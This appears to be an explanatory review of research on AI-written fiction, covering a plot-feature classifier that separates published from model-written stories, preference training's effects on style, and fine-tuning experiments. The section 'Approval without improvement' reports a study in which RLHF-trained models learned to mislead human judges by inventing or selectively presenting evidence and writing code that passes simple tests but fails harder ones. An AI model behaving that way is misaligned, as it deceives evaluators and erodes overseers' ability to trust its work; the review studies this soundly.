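*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of machine writing in features such as plot, which are harder to hide than stock phrases because changing them means rewriting the story. The study used Gemini to infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The collection averages about 4,750 words per story, around ten times the length of the excerpts in the 50-author experiment.

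GPT-5.1 reduced a sample of the stories to structured notes on features such as character, plot, time and setting. It then compared the notes and proposed questions that might separate the sources, such as how often the story jumps in time. Gemini 3 Flash answered 304 of these questions about every story, and its answers agreed well with people's on a sample of 240 (κ = 0.84). The researchers then trained a classifier on the answers to tell published stories from AI ones.

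They report its performance as macro-F1, which gives human and AI stories equal weight, even though there are five times as many AI stories. Labeling every story as AI-written would score about 45%.

| What the classifier used | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 30 most reliable plot and theme features | 84.8% |
| 39 style features | 85.8% |
| 257 plot and theme features | 93.2% |
| All 304 features | 96.0% |
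| The text itself | 99.7–99.9% |

Plot and theme alone therefore identify most AI stories. The differences also form a recognisable pattern:

| Share of stories | Published | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 59% | 38% |
| Emotion shown through the body | 38% | 81% |
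| Refers to specific texts or authors | 47% | 24% |

Writing teachers often tell students to show rather than tell. The models' stories show feelings almost mechanically, for example by describing fear as a tight chest and cold sweat, but they explain their themes outright. The weakness is how often the models repeat these choices. Neither is a fault in itself, and more than half of the published stories also explain their themes.

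Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to test whether better prose would disguise them. Gemini followed examples by professional writers and removed clichés, needless exposition and overwrought description. The classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. The small drop is less surprising given that the rewriting replaced individual passages and left the events alone, but it still shows that repairing sentences leaves most of these habits in place.

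The prompts may account for some of the gap. Published authors began with an idea, while the models began with a summary of someone else's finished story, which could have encouraged them to move from one listed event to the next. The questions also came from a search for differences between human and AI stories, so they exaggerate how much the two differ overall. Most importantly, the researchers tested no base models, so their results show which differences remain after post-training but not whether post-training caused them.

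### Approval without improvement

The clearest demonstration that RLHF can hide a weakness comes from tasks with known answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged whether the outputs were correct. For the reading questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on Arena votes.

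RLHF raised the share of outputs that people accepted as correct but barely changed how many were correct. Acceptance rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs. With the first reward model, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. The trained models learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly, and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

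The judges had three minutes for each reading question, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. Reading one in full at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes, so the judges had to rely on the model's argument and whatever they could find by skimming. Even before RLHF, they were wrong on more than 40% of these two-option questions. The models are old and small, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current chatbots mislead people. The mechanism is still relevant because training on hurried judgements rewards answers that look right on a quick read.

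Fiction has no correct answers to check against, so the closest substitute is the judgment of readers with more training or more time. Experts did reject the GPT-4o writing that general readers liked. But the analogy with Wen and colleagues' study is incomplete because neither group judged the same model's writing before preference training. Wen and colleagues could show that approval rose while quality did not improve, whereas the fiction experiments show only the gap between general readers' approval and experts' judgment after training.

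### A verdict on each weakness

The strongest evidence that training removes a weakness, rather than hiding it, is for incoherence. Olmo's base model tended to ramble, and an LLM judge nearly always preferred the finished models' stories. The improvement also holds in longer stories, since the AI stories in Russell and colleagues' collection have tighter chains of cause and effect than the published ones. No comparable test covers a novel. Much of the improvement probably comes from SFT, which teaches a model to answer the request. Sentences that sound literary but mean little are a separate problem.

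Clichés persist after preference training, though developers can hide their best-known signs. Preference training didn't create every stock phrase, but it can encourage more of them because raters like familiar text. Russell and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em dashes than earlier versions. Readers who rely on dashes to spot a chatbot may now miss it, but a classifier trained on the text of the stories still identifies AI writing almost perfectly.

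Most of the sameness comes from post-training, both SFT and preference training. Much of the missing range is suppressed rather than lost, since verbalized sampling recovers more varied premises, jokes and poems. The evidence that voice can be recovered is weaker. Olmo converged on one style even when explicitly told to keep each author's, and no experiment has shown that a different prompt brings the other voices back.

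All five of the current models that Russell and colleagues tested over-explain in their stories, even after post-training. Short comparisons can hide this problem, because a rater who sees 450 words from the middle of a story may not see the paragraph where the narrator states the lesson. The origin of over-explanation is unknown. Raters who reward clarity could have encouraged it, and Olmo's stories did become smoother during both SFT and DPO, but a base model might explain its themes just as often. Applying the same 304 questions to stories from Olmo's checkpoints would show whether post-training increases over-explanation, if the stories from each checkpoint were of similar length.

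General readers did not notice the weaknesses that expert readers found in the 2024 models' writing. Fine-tuning on an author's books led experts to prefer the model's writing instead, but only in short excerpts that followed a supplied summary. The training passages were no longer than 650 words, too short to teach a model how to build a subplot or delay a revelation. It is therefore unclear whether experts would still prefer the fine-tuned model's writing in a 5,000-word piece, and the findings on plot give some reason to doubt it.

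### Did fine-tuning uncover a skill or teach one?

The reversal after fine-tuning on books could mean that GPT-4o could always write well and that preference training had covered up the skill. It could also mean that fine-tuning taught the model something it had never been able to do, since each copy was trained on the complete works of one author.

Skobelev and colleagues' results show why good performance after fine-tuning isn't enough to choose between these explanations. They used existing models and also trained thousands of small networks on artificial languages, some from random starting weights. Those that started from random weights had no earlier skill to uncover, yet with enough examples the variety of their output approached that of the language they were learning.

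The less data a model needs to recover a skill, the stronger the evidence that it already had that skill. Dierking and colleagues' models regained the ability to follow instructions after brief training that contained no instructions. The models trained on books had far more material, all of it in the style they later had to imitate.

Another clue is memorisation. Russell and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which fine-tuning caused language models to recall copyrighted books word for word. If a model recites passages that were not in its fine-tuning data, it must have stored them during earlier training. But recalling stored sentences doesn't show that a model has the skill to write new ones, which is what the experts were judging.

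A better experiment would start with three versions of one model: the base model, the preference-trained model, and a preference-trained model whose pretraining data contained no literary fiction. Researchers would fine-tune each on increasing amounts of one author's work and ask experts to judge new stories after each increase. Fine-tuning would mostly be uncovering what pretraining had taught if the first two improved after only a few pages and the third needed several books, but it would mostly be teaching the models new skills if all three improved at the same rate.

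An easier test needs no fine-tuning. Experts could read many samples from the base model, mixed with human passages, and look for any that match the fine-tuned model's best work. Finding some regularly would show that the skill existed before preference training. Finding none would be weaker evidence that it didn't, because a base model may write a good page too rarely for a few hundred samples to include one.
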